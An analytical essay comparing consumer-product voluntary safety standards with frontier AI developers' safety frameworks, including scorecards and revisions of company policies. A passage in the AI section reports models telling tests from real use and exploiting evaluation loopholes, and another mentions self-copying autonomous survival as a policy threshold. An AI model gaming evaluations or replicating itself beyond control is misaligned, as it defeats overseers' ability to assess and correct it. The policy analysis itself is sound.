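A chain saw kicks back when the chain at the tip of the bar touches something, such as a branch, and the saw rears up towards the user. In 1979 kickback caused about 24,000 injuries that needed medical care. Emergency-room cases from chain saw accidents of all kinds had risen from 29,000 in 1976 to 53,000. According to the CPSC's *Commission Approves Mandatory Approach Toward Reducing Chain Saw Injuries From Kickback* (1980), most American manufacturers already fitted chain brakes and other safety devices as standard on saws for Canada and Western Europe, but American buyers generally had to pay extra for them.

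The CPSC first agreed to help the Chain Saw Manufacturers Association write a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own rule, but this effort failed. In December 1979 most members of the panel reviewing the industry's draft refused to support it without more testing. In June 1980 the CPSC voted to start work on a mandatory rule, though it kept negotiating with the manufacturers. It published a formal notice in May 1982.

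The CPSC's *Chain Saw Kickback Significantly Reduced* describes the stronger standard that manufacturers then accepted. The standard set a test for kickback energy and limited the calculated kickback to 45 degrees for petrol saws in the sizes consumers usually buy. Each saw also needed a front hand guard and at least two features that reduce the risk of kickback, such as a chain brake or a low-kickback chain. CPSC staff estimated that over 90% of the industry already complied, at little or no extra cost to buyers. The commissioners voted 3–0 to abandon the mandatory rule.

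The CPSC forecast that the standard would reduce kickback injuries by 70 to 80%, which would eventually mean at least 15,000 fewer injuries a year than the 22,000 in 1982. But about 15 million older saws without the safer chain were still in use. The threat of a mandatory rule probably helped, since the industry had offered a weaker draft standard before the CPSC began work on a rule. But better technology also arrived at about the same time. In limited CPSC tests in 1980, a new type of chain reduced kickback energy by as much as 74%.

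### Drawstrings on children's coats

Drawstrings on children's coats can catch on playground slides and school bus doors. Between 1985 and April 2011, the CPSC learned of 26 deaths, 18 of them involving a neck or hood drawstring, according to School Transportation News' *Consumer Product Safety Commission Targets Danger of Childrens Outwear Drawstrings*.

In 1997, ASTM published a voluntary standard that prohibited drawstrings at the neck or hood of coats in sizes 2T to 12 and limited those at the waist or hem in sizes up to 16. The CPSC (2011) noted that anyone could check a coat by looking at it, handling it and taking a few simple measurements.

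The agency's researchers found six drawstring deaths from 1997 to 2009. They calculated that deaths had fallen by 91% and that about 50 children were alive as a result, according to Andrew Seaman, a journalist who covered the study. *An analysis of children's clothing-related injuries cases reported by the media* gives a range of about 84 to 96% for the decline. The standard wasn't solely responsible, because from 1995 the federal road safety agency also promoted recalls of hazardous buses, safer bus designs and better driver training.

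In *Recommendation to Deem Children's Upper Outerwear with Drawstrings* (Midgett and Howell, 2010), CPSC staff advised the commissioners to act on the coats that still didn't comply with the voluntary standard. In 2011 the commissioners unanimously declared such coats a "substantial product hazard", which made the standard enforceable in practice without the agency having to write its own requirements. The law allowed this only because the CPSC could show that the standard had reduced injuries and that most of the industry followed it.

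### Gas heaters and woodstoves

Almost all manufacturers of unvented gas heaters complied with the private standard that Cheit studied, but the standard was too weak until its committee followed the CPSC in requiring an oxygen sensor. The federal rule did not last, because some states and cities wanted to ban the heaters altogether and petitioned for exemptions from it, but the private standard kept the sensor.

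At least 85% of the woodstove market already met UL's voluntary standard before the CPSC's labelling rule took effect. One staff member dismissed this figure because "it says nothing about the other 15 percent". Cheit thinks the rule added almost nothing, and that the CPSC had credited it with benefits the UL standard was already providing. If a standard would prevent 100 fires when everyone follows it, and 85% of stoves already comply, making it mandatory can prevent only about 15 more.

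But the share of stoves with UL certification had risen sharply after the CPSC proposed its rule, so the proposal may have done more good than the rule. Cheit argues that the government deserves credit for such improvements, and that the CPSC should have recognised them before deciding it still needed to regulate.

The CPSC now formally relies on the private standard for gas heaters. Its official list of such standards, the *Appendix to Part 1115* (1992), covers only one other product, the petrol chain saw, and had not changed by June 2026. The 1990 duty to report failures applies only to the standards on that list. A company need not report a failure to meet any other voluntary standard unless it has another duty to report, for instance because the product has a dangerous defect.

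### Portable generators

Portable generators give off carbon monoxide, which can kill people who run them in a house or garage during a power cut. The CPSC's *Voluntary Standard(s)* (2013) records at least 542 such deaths from 1999 to 2009. UL issued a voluntary standard for generators in March 2009, but it was too weak because it did not address carbon monoxide, the product's deadliest hazard. Four years later, CPSC staff were still asking for carbon monoxide requirements.

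The CPSC began considering a rule in 2006, according to its *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023). It paid the University of Alabama to build a low-emission prototype and had federal scientists run generators in the garage of a test house. It proposed a mandatory rule in 2016. UL and the manufacturers' association each added carbon monoxide requirements to their standards in 2018, as Consumer Reports (2023) notes. These requirements came 12 years after the agency's first notice, though Ann Marie Buerkle, who then led the CPSC, told ProPublica in *The Trump Administration Is Scuttling a Rule That Would Save People* that voluntary standards are "quick to complete".

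The revised UL standard seems very good. CPSC staff simulated what would happen to people in a house if someone restarted a generator after its safety system had shut it off. UL Standards & Engagement, which has an obvious interest in the result, reports that in 140,000 simulations only three people would have needed hospital admission and 22 others medical treatment. But the CPSC (2022) found that few generators on the market complied with either standard.

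Manufacturers disputed this when the agency proposed a stricter rule in 2023. Their association estimated that 80 to 85% of generators on the market would meet its standard by the end of that year, and that the standard was 98.3% effective, according to Power Progress' *Portable gen-set makers concerned about proposed CO rulemaking*. It argued that, at those levels, the law barred the CPSC from regulating. Compliance may have risen that quickly, but the estimate came from the industry, and the statute sets no numerical threshold for compliance.

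Generators killed about 74 people a year from 2004 to 2021, and Consumer Reports points out that deaths did not fall substantially. This is strong evidence against the earlier standards but much weaker evidence against the current ones, which covered only the last few years of that period and which few generators met.

### Table saws

American emergency departments treated an estimated 33,400 table saw injuries in 2015, about 30,800 of them caused by the blade, according to the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*. The voluntary standard requires a modular blade guard, which users can remove. By 2017, about 57% of the saws in use had this type of guard.

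The evidence on these guards conflicts. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, cites a CPSC survey of injuries in 2017 that found the risk was about seven times higher on saws without modular guards. But the CPSC found no change in injuries after the standard began to require the guards. If the guards cut the risk to a seventh on 57% of saws, total injuries should have fallen by about half, unless people were also using saws much more. A likely explanation is that owners of newer saws differ in other ways from owners of older ones. Product Safety Letter (2019) reports that modular guards were not in use in about 89% of the accidents.

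The standard was too weak even if every manufacturer followed it, because many people take the guard off. The CPSC wanted saws to limit the injury when a person touches the blade, and its staff expected the benefits to be much greater than the costs. It began work in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023, acknowledging the conflicting evidence on guards (CPSC, 2023). After 14 years of work, it withdrew the proposal (CPSC, 2025), and federal law still did not require table saws to have this protection.

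### Dressers and window blinds

Over 30 years, American emergency departments treated an estimated 96,321 children hurt by falling dressers and similar furniture, about 3,200 a year. More than four-fifths were under six. *Furniture and television tip-over injuries to children* describes the two tests in the 2019 version of the voluntary standard. A dresser had to stay upright twice, once when empty with all its drawers open and once with a 50-pound weight hanging from a single open drawer.

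The standard was meant to protect children up to age five, but a heavy child weighs about 60 pounds by their sixth birthday. The tests also never combined several open drawers with a child's weight, although a child climbing a dresser may well open more than one. Paediatricians and consumer groups argued that the standard was too weak, and in 2022 Congress ordered a mandatory one.

The case of window blinds shows how a committee's procedures can affect the standard it writes. Blind cords can strangle small children, and the industry had long had a voluntary standard. Consumer groups complained that manufacturers had shut them out of a technical subcommittee, and gained access to the process only after the CPSC intervened. The agency later issued a mandatory rule for custom-made blinds. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in 2023.

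### Cigarette lighters

Before 1994, children under five playing with lighters started more than 5,000 house fires a year, which killed about 150 people, according to the CPSC. Manufacturers gave up their own child-resistance standard in favour of a federal rule, so we can't tell from this case how well a voluntary standard would have worked, but there is unusually good evidence about the mandatory rule.

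Children under five started 71% of the lighter fires in a sample from before the rule, but only 48% in a later sample. Fires started by children under five fell by 58% relative to those started by older children. If families had smoked less or kept fewer lighters at home, fires started by older children should have fallen as well. The rule prevented an estimated 100 deaths in 1998, as the CPSC had predicted.

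However, a legal expert told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the rule took ten years from the decision to act. If the rule could have prevented 100 deaths a year during that time, issuing it even five years sooner would have saved about 500 lives.

Lighters also have a separate voluntary standard for mechanical faults. In November 2001 the manufacturers' own association asked the CPSC to make that standard mandatory because many imported lighters did not meet it, according to Elder and Khanna's *Cigarette Lighter Status Report*. The commissioners granted the petition three years later, but by 2012 the agency had still not issued the rule.

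### How many firms comply

The CPSC's legal power to regulate depends partly on how many firms comply with voluntary standards, but the agency usually doesn't know the number. In *A More Active Role in Voluntary Standards Development Should Be Considered* (2012), the GAO found that people in industry and consumer groups generally believed compliance was high, reaching 90% for some standards, but nobody routinely tracked it. The CPSC had not run a formal programme to test products against voluntary standards since 2002, and its databases did not record whether a voluntary standard covered a product.

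The people the GAO interviewed thought compliance was lower for cheap products, online sales, goods made overseas and industries with many manufacturers. Some small and foreign firms did not know which standards applied to them. Established firms face pressure from retailers and lawsuits, so average compliance can be high even if sellers who face neither often fail to comply.

The CPSC also had limited influence over what the standards required. In 2012, about 25 of its employees followed 68 standards, as many as the agency could manage, while ASTM alone had more than 12,000 for products of all kinds. CPSC staff could attend committee meetings, present injury data and even draft text, but agency rules barred them from voting or leading a committee because the CPSC didn't want to appear to endorse a standard. The GAO recommended that the agency consider a more active role, and in 2016 the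 CPSC changed its rules to let staff vote and hold leadership positions with the executive director's approval.

Cheit had argued much earlier that voting made little difference. Private committees rarely decide issues by counting votes, and strong opposition from almost any member usually makes the others hesitate. Cheit thought the government should simply take part in more committees.

A change in the law in 2008 seems to have mattered more. Consumer representatives told the GAO that committees used to ignore the CPSC's advice or vote it down. Once Congress ordered mandatory standards for infant products and gave the agency a faster procedure for writing them, manufacturers knew that a weak voluntary standard would lead to a stricter federal one. The representatives said that committees then accepted much more of the CPSC's advice and that the standards became more protective.

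### Adler's and Cheit's assessments

In *Reflections of an Unapologetic Safety Regulator*, published in The Regulatory Review, Robert Adler argues that safety rules are usually very effective and that the procedures Congress added in 1981 have crippled the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Adler joined the agency in 1973, became a commissioner in 2009 and led it from 2019 to 2021. By his count, it issued about 24 safety rules from 1973 to 1981, or three a year, but only ten under the new procedures in the next 40 years. It has issued 25 since 2008 under a faster procedure for infant products. Adler challenges anyone to show that the steps added in 1981 have made the rules better.

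The count is good evidence that the procedures slow the agency down, though the duty to rely on voluntary standards began in the same year and must explain part of the drop. Adler's evidence that regulation works is weaker. He cites declines over the life of the CPSC, including 80% in crib deaths, 43% in residential fires and 88% in baby walker injuries. But simple comparisons over decades can't separate the effects of federal rules from those of voluntary standards, better medicine or changes in how people live.

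Baby walker injuries fell 56%, from 20,100 in 1995 to 8,800 in 1999, according to *The Reasons and Associated Injuries Related to Baby Walkers Use Among Children*. The CPSC issued its current mandatory standard more than ten years later, so a voluntary standard may deserve much of the credit in one of Adler's best examples. Adler also acknowledges that rules can backfire. A CPSC rule to make children's sleepwear less flammable led manufacturers to use flame retardants that may have been toxic.

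Cheit was much less sure that public standards are better. He judged two of the four government standards in his study reasonable and two too strict. Of the four private standards, he judged two reasonable, one too strict and one too lax. In all four cases, the government agencies tended to overestimate the benefits of their rules and underestimate the costs. The private committees showed no such pattern. Cheit compared only four pairs, and chose products that had both kinds of standard, so his results don't show how often either kind works in general. But they are evidence against the common belief that private standards are always weak.

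He concluded that the government should concentrate on what private bodies tend to neglect. Testing organisations such as UL have little reason to write a standard for a product with a small market. They also avoid hazards that take years to cause harm, because studying them is too expensive. Engineers at the gas industry's own laboratory agreed that the government should study the long-term effects of breathing fumes from heaters.

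### Why the record can mislead

The best-documented cases overrepresent the failures of voluntary standards. The CPSC usually considers a rule only after it finds a voluntary standard inadequate, and the rulemaking then produces injury estimates, compliance surveys and public arguments. If voluntary standards worked for 90 products out of 100, the agency would mostly investigate the other ten, and anyone reading only its rulemaking files would conclude that voluntary standards nearly always fail.

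The known successes may also be a biased sample. The CPSC measured the effect of the drawstring standard carefully, but it needed evidence of success before it could act against coats that didn't comply. It endorsed the chain saw standard after learning that most of the industry already met it. The great majority of voluntary standards have no comparable published evaluation.

The same problem affects comparisons between voluntary and mandatory standards. Mandatory rules often cover hazards that industry found difficult or expensive to fix, which makes the rules look less effective. But agencies also tend to act after an unusually bad run of accidents, when injuries would probably have fallen somewhat even without a rule. These cases can't establish what share of voluntary standards work, but they are more useful for explaining why a particular standard succeeded or failed.

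### What separates the successes from the failures

| Product | Was the voluntary standard strong enough? | Did firms follow it? | What happened to injuries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saws | Probably, after the first draft failed | Over 90% | The CPSC forecast 70–80% fewer kickback injuries |
| Drawstrings | Yes | Enough for the CPSC to find substantial compliance | Deaths fell by 91%, partly because buses became safer |
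| Gas heaters | Not until it required the oxygen sensor | Nearly all | No reliable figures |
| Generators | Not before 2018 | Few in 2022; industry expected 80–85% by the end of 2023 | About 74 deaths a year from 2004 to 2021 |
| Table saws | No | About 57% of saws in use had the guard in 2017 | No discernible change |
| Dressers | No | Unclear | About 3,200 children a year needed emergency care |
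| Lighters (mechanical faults) | The industry thought so | Many imports did not | No reliable figures |

The successful standards dealt directly with the main cause of injury and depended little on the user. A coat without a drawstring protects a child whether or not the parents know about the danger. Table saw guards, by contrast, protect people only while owners leave them on, and the early generator standard did not cover carbon monoxide.

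Cost also mattered. Leaving out a drawstring costs a manufacturer almost nothing, and the new chain saws cost buyers little or no more than the old ones. Some firms already had the necessary technology, so the committee only had to persuade the others to adopt it. Manufacturers resisted much more when the remedy was a new and expensive system, as with table saws.

Compliance was high when someone other than the manufacturer could check the product and refuse to buy or sell it. Anyone could see whether a garment had a drawstring, and gas utilities refused uncertified heaters. Shops sold imported lighters without checking whether they met the standard, so manufacturers who followed it had to compete with cheaper lighters that did not.

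Finally, industry often improved a standard when it expected the government to act. The chain saw and generator standards became stronger after the CPSC began work on a rule, and the gas heater committee required the sensor only after the agency had required it. The timing doesn't prove that the threat of regulation caused each change, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. It also fits what consumer representatives saw on the committees for infant products after 2008.

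Congress told the CPSC to rely on voluntary standards, but its 1981 amendments weakened the threat of mandatory rules, which made it harder for the agency to push industry into writing good standards. If the CPSC can finish only one ordinary rule every four years, a manufacturer has good reason to doubt that its product will be next. The American Prospect (2019) describes how one law firm, Bracewell, helped industries hold off rules on window cords, generators and table saws, and argues that the agency's statute made this fairly easy.

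## How far a developer's framework resembles a product standard

We can learn about AI from the record of product standards only to the extent that a safety framework resembles a consensus standard, and on most points it doesn't. Five of the six differences below make a framework less likely to work. The sixth, how fast the product changes, probably favours the framework.

| Point of comparison | Consensus product standard | Developer's framework | Is the framework more likely to work? |
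|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | A committee with competing interests | Usually one company | Less, though a careful company can go further than its rivals would agree to |
| Who may change it? | The committee, after a vote | The company | Less |
| Can an outsider repeat its tests? | Usually | Rarely | Much less |
| Does anyone count the injuries? | Yes, from hospital records | Hardly, because catastrophes are so rare | Less |
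| Who presses for compliance? | Retailers, utilities, courts | Some business customers, and courts for other kinds of harm | Less |
| How fast does the product change? | Over years | Within months | More, because a committee would fall behind |

### Authors and revisions

An American standards body must announce a new standard publicly and name the groups with a stake in it. Anyone directly affected then has 30 days to ask for information or comment, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits these bodies. An AI developer can publish its safety framework without taking these steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many frameworks share, such as conditions for halting development, but notes that each policy is unique.

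Some developers share the work of writing a framework with outside organizations. Staff from the Chinese developer Z.AI and from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* together (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This collaboration is still much narrower than a standards committee on which competitors and consumer advocates can object.

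A developer has an advantage in writing its framework alone, because a committee may settle for what its least willing members will accept. Anthropic did not have to persuade any of its rivals before it published the first framework in 2023.

A sole author can also revise a framework faster than most committees could. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows five versions between September 2023 and February 2026, or a new one about every seven months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) concludes that international risk management standards are more systematic than developers' frameworks, but often abstract and too slow to keep up with frontier AI.

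AI developers have another advantage over manufacturers. When the chain saw standard improved, people still owned about 15 million older saws. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user at once. It loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, since it can't recall the copies.

### Tests, injuries and outside pressure

Anyone with a suitable timer can check whether a mower blade stops within three seconds. Most frameworks don't allow this kind of check because they set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to someone trying to cause harm) without specifying how much help is meaningful. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is easier to check. A model reaches it if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.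 An outsider could apply this test only with access to OpenAI's internal records.

A mower's blade doesn't stop faster because it is being tested, but an AI model may behave differently in a test, so even a precise test of a model can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Product regulators can also count injuries to see whether a standard is working. A developer that has had no catastrophe can't easily tell whether its safeguards worked or it was lucky. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at a standards conference in July 2026 discussed using capability thresholds and threat models in place of the missing data. This is sensible, but it only shows what a model could do, not how many people have been harmed.

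Outside pressure is weaker too. No business stands between AI developers and the public the way gas utilities stood between heater manufacturers and households. Insurers normally set prices using past claims, and there have been almost none for catastrophic AI risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. These cases may well make developers more careful with vulnerable users. But safety frameworks mostly deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could lose such a case without having broken its framework.

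### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed evidence on what frameworks contain comes from a study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management. The study, released in December 2025 and later revised, covers the twelve companies that had published a framework as they promised at the Seoul summit. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

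One criterion asks whether a company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area:

- Meta scored 75%. It lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
- xAI, which makes the Grok models, scored 50%. It gives a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but none for loss of control.
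- Google DeepMind scored 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and doesn't define the phrase.

A harder criterion requires a limit that combines severity with probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what probability would be acceptable.

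Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve companies on each criterion. To illustrate the calculation, suppose one company scores 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 70%. Their averages are 50% and 40%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each criterion would average 80%.

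| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could adopt risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

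### Discretion, competitors and oversight

Developers tend to use weak wording for the commitments that would burden them most. Many say they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting development when it can't supply adequate safeguards.

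Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without them. DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework.

This reasoning makes some sense for a single company. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help prevents little harm, and a strict company may lose business for nothing. But if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the worst one already available, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the total increase in danger has no limit. The lawn mower rule avoids this problem because a blade has to stop within three seconds, however slowly a competitor's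 blade stops.

Oversight is also scarce. Only Anthropic described an executive with clear responsibility for the framework, and seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Companies scored somewhat better on third-party audits. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised one every year, and Anthropic promised one roughly every year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

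### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company would do badly if it had good private practices but wrote little down, and would do well if it had an excellent document but ignored it. They scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was wise. On the risk criterion, a company could probably score well while accepting an enormous risk if it defined that risk clearly.

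The benchmark comes from older industries that took decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company is 18% safe. They didn't score any product standards, so the study can't show that a standards committee would have written something better.

The scores also depend on the rater's judgement. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20% because it considered much more than frameworks. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are therefore better evidence of what is missing across the industry than of which company is safest.

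### Grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a newer assessment in July 2026. Its panel of seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July and December, allow a comparison over time. These are the grades for safety frameworks alone:

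| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |

Four of the five companies ended with higher scores than they started with, but DeepMind and xAI scored lower in the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index than in the December edition. The other four companies in the 2026 index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had no published framework and received a D- or an F.

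The panel's criticisms closely match SaferAI's. The panel found few numerical thresholds and little independent oversight, and it objected that companies excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow them. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the institute had its own panel do the grading but used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence. Anthropic rose even though its framework evidently became less demanding in one respect. Reviewers praised the framework as the most detailed, but one of them thought its retreat from a promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

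Frameworks also compare badly with other ways of governing AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examines six approaches, including American medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act, and considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in institutional design. This is one person's judgement, using Rost's own scheme.

### A consensus standard in draft

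No consensus standard for frontier AI risk is finished yet, but a committee has begun to write one. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join the project, titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an accredited American standards body, is running it. The Frontier Model Forum has welcomed the project, and the Forum's director said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself".

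Related work could supply some of the missing pieces:

- An international proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would set common methods for benchmarking AI systems and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that it aims to make results more consistent and comparable, which would help outsiders to repeat a developer's tests.
- European standards bodies are writing a standard on AI risk management. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, one of its editors works at SaferAI and also edits the ISO/IEC proposal.
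- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted templates for documenting AI models and datasets. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that the agency will revise the draft after public comment and then offer it to a standards body.

The INCITS project would change who writes the rules, the first difference in the comparison. The resulting standard could also affect companies that never promised to follow it, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they use national and industry standards.

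The committee faces a difficult choice about how detailed to make the standard. At the July conference, speakers considered how to write standards general enough to last, and how to certify systems that developers keep retraining. General wording would last longer, but if it is too general, almost any developer could claim to comply. Precise tests would be much more useful to outsiders, though the committee might have to replace them every few months. The committee could perhaps set out the general duties in the standard and publish the tests separately, so that it could revise the tests more often.

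### Should we judge frameworks as drafts?

Defenders of frameworks can object that these criticisms are unfair to documents only a few years old. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic promised from the start to update its policy regularly, and Anthropic (2026) presents the latest version as the result of more than two years of learning what worked. Early product standards could also be poor, as the first one for portable generators was.

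The objection is fair for risk analysis. Nobody can yet calculate the yearly probability that a model will help cause a pandemic, and a company that published a precise figure might only be pretending to know. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats many of the difficulties as unsolved research questions.

It is much less convincing for governance. A company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer, hire an auditor or promise not to suppress an evaluator's report. At least one competitor's framework already includes a risk officer, and at least one includes an auditor.

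Drafts should also improve with revision, but frameworks haven't done so reliably. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI set up a team to look for new kinds of risk and admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version that SaferAI scored had no such commitment. DeepMind improved its framework by extending it to cover manipulation and models that pursue unintended goals, but it also made some thresholds vaguer. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 mentions only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for such changes, or may have changed the document but not its practices, but outsiders can't tell unless the company explains them.

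The generator standard improved only after the CPSC proposed its own rule, so we should expect frameworks to improve mainly where someone outside the company can demand it.

Developers already use these draft frameworks to decide whether to release dangerous models, and California and the European Union have built laws around them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit internal experimentation better than public accountability. If that is right, a framework can be a reasonable working document for the company that wrote it but give regulators little basis for believing that the company's risks are under control.

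## When developers' safety frameworks have failed

A company can publish a careful safety framework and still behave much as it would have without one, even if it never openly breaks a promise. It can word its promises too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it kept them, change them before they apply, or take risks they don't cover. If it does break a promise, outsiders may have no way of finding out. Each of these problems has occurred since 2023, but companies have also stopped or delayed valuable work several times because of safety concerns.

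### Eight promises to the White House

The broadest check on whether AI companies keep their promises covers voluntary commitments they made to the White House before most of them had safety frameworks. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

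*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. For instance, the commitment on model weights became three questions: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

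Of the 16 companies, OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, but it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. Some of the 16 companies barely develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them. The scores are therefore weak evidence that companies guard their weights badly, but much better evidence that the public can't tell how well they do it. Wang and colleagues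 blame this on the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance.

The wording was also a problem. The companies agreed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have argued that its next model was exempt. In September, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

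### Promises too vague to break

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the capability thresholds in its framework had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk. But passing those tests didn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

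When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added safeguards. Since October 2024, its policy had required it to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so uncertainty was a reason for caution. In May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it developed better filters because of the policy. We have only Anthropic's word for that, but the claim is plausible and probably the best evidence that a framework can change what a company builds.

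OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models left more room for interpretation, as its handling of Astra showed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, although some of the work continued. OpenAI had acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, so a critic or regulator would have found it very hard to prove a breach.

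### Promises changed before they applied

Some revisions reflect what a company has learned. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level the policy described, wasn't dangerous enough to need those safeguards. Under the revised policy, reaching that level would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. People may disagree with the judgement, but Anthropic published its reasons.

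Another change is harder to defend because Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard just before activating ASL-3 in May 2025. The standard lists the kinds of thief that Anthropic must be able to protect its model weights from. Until that month, the only insiders it left out were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. On 14 May, according to its version history, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and it called this a minor revision. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have met the earlier version.

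The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. In 2024 the company restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest measures are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

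The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that both rivals can make such an argument, it will match their safety measures and delay if it has to.
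- If one rival is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell, it has no commitment to delay.

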